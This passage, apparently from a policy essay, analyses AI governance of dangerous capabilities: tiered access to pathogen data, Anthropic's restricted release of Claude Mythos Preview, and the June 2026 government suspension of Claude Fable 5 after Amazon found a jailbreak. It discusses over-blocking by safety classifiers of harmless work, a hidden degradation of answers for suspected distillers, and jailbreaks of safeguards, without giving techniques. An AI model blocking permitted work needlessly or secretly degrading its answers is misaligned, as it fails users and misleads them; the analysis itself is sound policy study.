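| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
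| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as transmissibility | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment of this kind, scientists run their software where the data is stored and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but they don't use these environments to train large AI models, which would need much more computing power.

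The rules would cover only newly created data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying cases, and scientists could appeal. Private laboratories would also have to comply. Bloomfield and colleagues chose these features largely because earlier research oversight let funders judge their own grantees and used vague standards that produced inconsistent decisions. They criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the policies on dual-use research, but their definitions of the levels also use it. They expect the board to replace it with objective rules about particular viruses and types of data, which would be a large job and one the proposal depends on.

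Restrictions during an epidemic could do serious harm, so the proposal would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Somebody would have to lift them within days, because the first sequences of a new virus are valuable immediately.

The main scientific uncertainty is whether a model needs the restricted data to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that it needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from such data. Maiwald and colleagues' findings offer some support for the assumption, because their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family. But most of the data relevant to those models is already public, and rules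 for new data cannot restrict it.

If the controls did work, they would make it safer to publish biology models, because fewer people could get the data needed to make them dangerous. The alternative is to control the models themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data proposal with NTI's January 2026 framework, which would base access to a biological AI tool on its risk. Controlling the tools could address dangers that come from old data, but only where developers keep the riskiest weights private.

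### The case for openness and the reply

Open models have made much of this research possible. Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2 in full so that other scientists could examine it, reproduce the work and build on it. O'Brien's group released its models so that others could study the effects of removing data. Outsiders who have the weights can run tests that a company's interface would not allow, and can publish the results without the company's permission. Embedded evaluators such as METR provide some of the same scrutiny for closed models, but the company chooses them and can redact what they write.

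Open models also limit the power of a few companies. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and many more providers of open ones, although few open models attract many users. A hospital or a small software company can run an open model on its own machines, and nobody can later withdraw it or raise the price.

Supporters also argue that openness helps defence because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Zhang doubts that this still holds for the most capable models, because an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders must protect everything and may hesitate to trust unreliable AI tools in important systems. Zhang's argument seems right for flaws that users are slow to patch. It is less convincing for neglected software whose volunteer maintainers would never qualify for a company's trusted-access programme, since an open model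 may be the only strong one they can use.

The best reply to the case for openness is that publication cannot be undone and tests are imperfect. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that waits can still publish later, and a six-month delay would preserve much of the benefit to research. The delay would harm competition more, because customers want current models. Delay therefore makes most sense for a model that is clearly ahead of every open one in a dangerous skill, since its developer can still withhold a capability that open models don't offer.

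## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix those weaknesses before anyone else had a comparable tool.

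### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

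Maintainers had already patched these examples. For many still unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

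The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

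The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say how well the model would do against good defences. The model failed to complete a second simulated network. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

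Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for these abilities, and attributed them to general skill in coding and reasoning. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it is plausible. If it is true, any rival improving its own programming models would probably acquire the same abilities.

### The example of GPT-2

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own reproduction.

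Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and the feared widespread misuse did not follow its release. The case is a fair warning about such announcements, but it differs from Mythos Preview in two ways. OpenAI was mostly guessing at what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. Defenders also had a long list of repairs to make in 2026, while they could do little during the 2019 delay because no patch protects readers against fluent text.

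### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic began with 11 partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants itself, but maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

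Members could use the model to search their own code and the open-source code they relied on for flaws, and to test their systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay for access. It also gave open-source organisations $4 million, of which $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits could pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the volunteers who would have to check and install those patches got a small share of the support.

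Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Its staff or outside security firms reproduced each flaw they reviewed, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers. Maintainers were used to coordinated disclosure on a much smaller scale.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches installed. In June it also released a public model of the same class, with safeguards. In October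 it moved Glasswing members into one of three tiers of a broader programme open to applications from security professionals.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own trusted-access programme two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that verifies users' identities and offers $10 million in credits for defensive work. Maintainers and attackers can make the same request, so the company would judge the user as well as the request.

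In April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By May it offered three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Who gets it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
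| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for tasks such as reviewing code and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure | The fewest refusals, with stronger verification and monitoring |

OpenAI trained the third version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the first. The public therefore already had the capability, and OpenAI relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse, while Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

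OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders, including small firms that no company would think to invite, but anyone who gets past the public model's safeguards has the full capability. Anthropic's approach does not depend on such safeguards, which Anthropic said no company had yet made strong enough, but it leaves out nearly everyone. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing included only about 200 even after the June expansion.

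### The adaptation buffer

The case for a head start rests on what Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the adaptation buffer. This is the limited period between when a dangerous capability first appears in a leading model and when it reaches models that almost anyone can use. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

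Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A government can track the most advanced systems by watching a few huge computing clusters. But to stop people from using a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner thinks such a policy would eventually be invasive and ineffective.

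The comparison with nuclear weapons supports her argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a leading model, but not for running a smaller model with last year's abilities.

Toner accepts short delays, including keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. She also wants better forecasts so preparation can start earlier. Her suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive products before attackers have them, and planning for recovery from major attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls adaptation a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do.

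She does not promise that a buffer will be long enough. Rapid progress could bring several threats at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Forecasting has also proved difficult. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

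Project Glasswing is a good test of the theory because it is possible to measure, at least partly, how much defenders repaired and how long they had.

### How much got repaired

Anthropic's first figures showed that repairing flaws was slower than finding them. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

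The security company VulnCheck has since tracked the programme through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and their status. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

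Anthropic's own dashboard gives a better result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that the dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report. The share repaired depends heavily on which numbers one uses:

| Measure, as of 2 November 2026 | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed, among all findings | 217 | 37,966 | 0.6% |
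| Marked fixed, among flaws fixed or reported | 217 | 5,083 | 4.3% |
| Fix published, among flaws reported | 629 | 5,087 | 12.4% |

The first row is unfair to the maintainers because they had not heard of most of the findings. The last row is probably closest to the truth, but still poor. According to The Next Web, maintainers had patched 97 flaws of all severities by late May, so they patched about 530 more in a little over five months. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years.

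That projection is probably too gloomy. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September, so many maintainers may have had only weeks to respond. Some reports were also mistaken, and dismissing those took volunteers' time but left no one exposed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity.

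The ledger also omits what the partners fixed in their own products, as Cornelißen points out. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Businesses used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes to their repairing their own code. The head start therefore seems to have worked much better for companies with paid security teams than for volunteers, even though those companies also depend on the volunteers' code.

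By October Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This gets reports out faster, but it moves the checking from a company with billions in revenue to maintainers, who are often unpaid. Funding reviewers and maintainers would probably have protected more users than spending the same amount on more searching.

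### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but it took less time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that such models "have now arrived". They were describing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that was strong at building exploits and had no meaningful safeguards.

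Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also judged GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable for an open model. Its weights had been public for about a month by then. Defenders thus had roughly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable model that nobody could withdraw. That is slightly less than the six to seven months by which Epoch AI estimates open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity.

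The end of the buffer did not bring an immediate disaster. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because an attacker can run a downloaded model in private and victims may not learn which tools the attacker used.

The spread of these abilities has also changed coordinated disclosure. The usual 90-day window made sense when a flaw would probably stay secret for months, but two models may now find the same flaw within weeks. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It will allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

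A shorter disclosure window is right if attackers would find the flaw anyway, because secrecy then protects nobody and a deadline encourages repair. If they would not, it gives them details they lacked. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in the ledger in early September and about 1,670 in early November. Some of these may be flaws that others had found first, but the total does not show how many.

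### Objections to the restricted release

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was largely a marketing campaign. At first Anthropic had published little evidence for its claims, and calling a model "too dangerous to release" is flattering publicity for a company that sells AI. By November Garrity had traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them.

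The low number of attacks could mean either that the flaws were not very useful to attackers or that maintainers fixed the useful ones in time. The share of the year's total leaves out flaws that partners found but did not credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it also has a commercial interest in this debate.

An independent analysis, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released later in April, was two to three months ahead.

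Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on finding them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Its advantage in this work may be more that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

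Anthropic's announcement was good publicity, and the danger was also real. The programmer Simon Willison reached a similar judgement on the day of the announcement, writing in the title of his article that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison 2026). The evidence that the model's skill at building exploits justified restricting it is stronger than the evidence that only Mythos Preview could find the flaws.

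Others may reasonably object that a private company decided whom to protect first. Most of the launch partners were large American technology companies, several of which invest in or do business with AI developers. A rural hospital or a foreign electricity company had no say. Anthropic can reply that repairing a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update, including the hospital. This is a good reason to start with the makers of common software, but those repairs do not fix flaws in an organisation's own specialised systems.

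Anthropic conceded part of this point when it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Until one exists, a company could publish its admission criteria, give reasons when it rejects an applicant and let an outsider hear appeals, all without revealing any vulnerabilities. Later in the year, an executive order on testing AI models gave the US government a larger role.

Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor, even though the programme was meant to limit the model to trusted users. Each additional member protects more software but also adds employees and contractors whose accounts someone might steal. The WHO group faced the same difficulty in 2012, when it considered sending the full H5N1 papers to many laboratories. Unlike the journals, Anthropic could cut off a stolen account, because the model stayed on its own computers or those of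 its cloud partners.

The restriction seems justified despite the last objection, that five months was too short. It gave the makers of major browsers and operating systems time to repair flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 might otherwise have found first, although most of the reported open-source flaws remained unfixed. The public did not lose a great deal, because Anthropic continued to sell other capable models and the general release of the same class followed in June.

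### Why a new pathogen would need a longer buffer

Five months is a useful amount of time in cybersecurity because a software repair is information. A programmer, or the model that found the flaw, can write a patch in hours or days. Computers can test it thousands of times overnight, and distributing it is cheap.

Some software takes much longer to patch. Operators cannot casually restart the computers that run a power station, and a flaw in a shared technical standard may require many companies to change their products together. For these systems, the delay comes from installing the patch, which a better model does little to speed up.

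Developing protection against a new pathogen is slow even before manufacturing begins. Scientists must identify the pathogen, design a vaccine or drug, and then wait weeks or months for tests in people to show whether it is safe and effective. COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but regulators did not authorise the first ones until about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and billions of people waited longer for a dose.

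AI could speed up vaccine design, but trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond. A vaccine also does not remove the underlying weakness as a patch does, because protection can fade and the virus can evolve. Defenders might not know which pathogen to prepare for, whereas Glasswing's partners could search the programs that attackers would target.

For biology, Toner therefore mostly suggests defences that work against many pathogens: screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. Several would take years, far longer than companies have recently kept a lead over open models. Governments would have to start before a company announces a dangerous biology model, because a company that withheld such a model for five months could not expect the vaccine to be ready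 by the end of that period.

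## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released a model of the kind it had withheld in April, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Amazon found a jailbreak, and US officials worried about the hacking ability that the safeguards were meant to block. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access, and the company shut the model down for everyone.

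### One model under two names

Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Such a fallback is less annoying than a refusal because someone with a harmless question usually still gets a good answer.

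The classifiers also screened for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic feared that distillers would copy Fable's abilities and release them without safeguards. A further restriction, apparently aimed at people developing competing models, would make Fable less effective without the user's knowledge. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This secrecy is a drawback because users who are restricted by mistake won't know to report it.

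Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said it wanted to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, which some business customers disliked.

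### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, which Anthropic described in July when it published more detail about the classifiers.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits for an authorised security test | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
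| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. It blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it went further and blocked almost every query.

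Such a policy mostly affects innocent people, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 200 is harmful. The classifier is quite accurate, but there are so many harmless requests that even a small error rate among them produces far more wrongful blocks than correct ones.

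If the company loosened the classifier so that it caught 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests instead of 20,000, but let through ten harmful requests instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the nine extra harmful requests would help someone do. Stopping them would not justify 15,000 needless interruptions if they would help someone find flaws that free tools also find, but it would if one of them would help someone make a pandemic virus.

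The interruptions also affect some users more than others. Someone using Fable to edit marketing copy will rarely trigger a classifier, while a security engineer may trigger one all day. Some security professionals complained publicly that Fable blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

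Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials, on a call scheduled to discuss something else. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two different accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June. An administration official said that officials had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day, trying unsuccessfully to get it to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic seems to have had a real chance to respond before the order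 in the first account but not in the second.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company would "until further notice" need a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

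On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Anthropic had accepted. The company would look for security risks and deal with them proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

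When the government paused gain-of-function funding in 2014, it published the steps that would end the pause, but it set no comparable public condition for ending the suspension of Fable and Mythos. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the controls and who would decide. The suspension still ended after 18 days, while the funding pause lasted 38 months. One company could change its software quickly, and losing customers every day gave it strong reasons to agree to terms, which covered future models as well as the jailbreak.

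### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's formal reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

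No such evaluation appears to be public. Jassy's call took place on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday, so any government assessment of Amazon's finding must have taken about a day. Officials may have relied on earlier work, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. But that work would not explain what they learned on 11 June that changed their minds.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, made a fuller case on 13 June, based on conversations with people inside and outside the government. He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, users would have access to abilities that Anthropic had promoted as dangerous. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According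 to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Sacks was right that a release like this depends heavily on its safeguards. But safeguards can fail in part, because a jailbreak that gets one kind of answer may not work for others. Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, which reproduces Sacks's post, points out that the request was ambiguous. Anthropic could block one technique in days, but nobody could promise there would never be another.

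In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models for this, no leading company could release a new one. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

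Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Amazon's spokesperson said little except that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, so commercial hostility is not an obvious motive.

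Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders know how serious the jailbreak was mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in calling it minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, but The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that she had reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. An independent tester could settle the main factual question fairly easily by giving the same task to Fable and several weaker models, then publishing only which of them succeeded, without revealing the technique.

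On the evidence available, Anthropic was probably right about the severity. Amazon and the government had the evidence to rebut its specific claims if they were false, and neither appears to have done so publicly. But officials had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic had been warning publicly for two months about how dangerous this kind of model was, and one capable tester had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

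The government may have had other motives. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as punishment. Sacks denied any connection. The government could have made that denial easier to believe by publishing its evidence, or by explaining why it had not restricted other models that could reportedly do the same things.

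### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, leaving the underlying model as good at hacking as before. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

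How much the repair achieved depends on whose account is correct. If, as Anthropic said, the technique had reached only into the safety margin, the repair prevented very little harm. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company's own tests showed that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevented it.

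If Sacks was right that the jailbreak gave people the use of a cyberweapon, then blocking one technique left the weapon available to anyone who found another. On either account, this classifier did little to make the public safer. Its main effect was probably to let both sides end the dispute.

Anthropic relaxed its rules less than three months later. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets anyone look for software vulnerabilities, though requests to write exploits or carry out simulated attacks still go to a weaker model. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a technique that mainly got it to identify vulnerabilities. The newer policy seems sensible, since defenders need this help and attackers could soon get it from the open-weight model GLM-5.3. It also suggests that the public did not need protection from most of the behaviour in Amazon's report.

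### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many kinds of target or attack does it work?
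- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The total determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

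Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would presumably have scored zero too. One party to the dispute drafted the scale, so it is a little convenient that the scale would have decided the dispute in that party's favour. The principle is still sound for deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Its weakness is that the comparison changes as other models improve, unlike the fixed baselines that companies use for their biological thresholds.

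The draft also needs an independent scorer, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain and a box for it on a form would not have resolved that. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already tests models and safeguards, but its parent department also issued the order. CAISI could work with a tester outside the government and publish the score with a short explanation.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable. AI Frontiers calls it much more transparent than usual, because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies. They can also publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and excludes jailbreaks that concern biological or chemical weapons.

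### Narrower safeguards and access for biologists

The broad biology safeguards blocked much harmless use. Users who asked about laboratory results or school biology often got the weaker model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful content with advice from outside experts, and had trained the classifier on new examples.

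The company defended its original policy by saying the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good argument if the broad block is temporary. Programmers and lawyers lost little from a filter on virology, while a classifier that was too narrow could have let the model help someone make a weapon.

Even after the August update, Fable passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research. A more accurate classifier would not entirely solve the problem, because legitimate research can look dangerous. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic therefore needs to know who the user is, as in cybersecurity.

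Anthropic promised in June to open a trusted-access programme for biology. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. A parallel Cyber Verification Program vets security professionals. Anthropic said in November that it had expanded both programmes. Organisations can apply to them for access to Mythos 5.2.

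Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. The reduction reflects both a more accurate classifier and a looser rule, which now permits searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also made a privacy concession to business customers, who will be able to keep the data it needs for detecting misuse on their own cloud storage under a new system. Eligible customers can avoid the 30-day retention until that system is ready.

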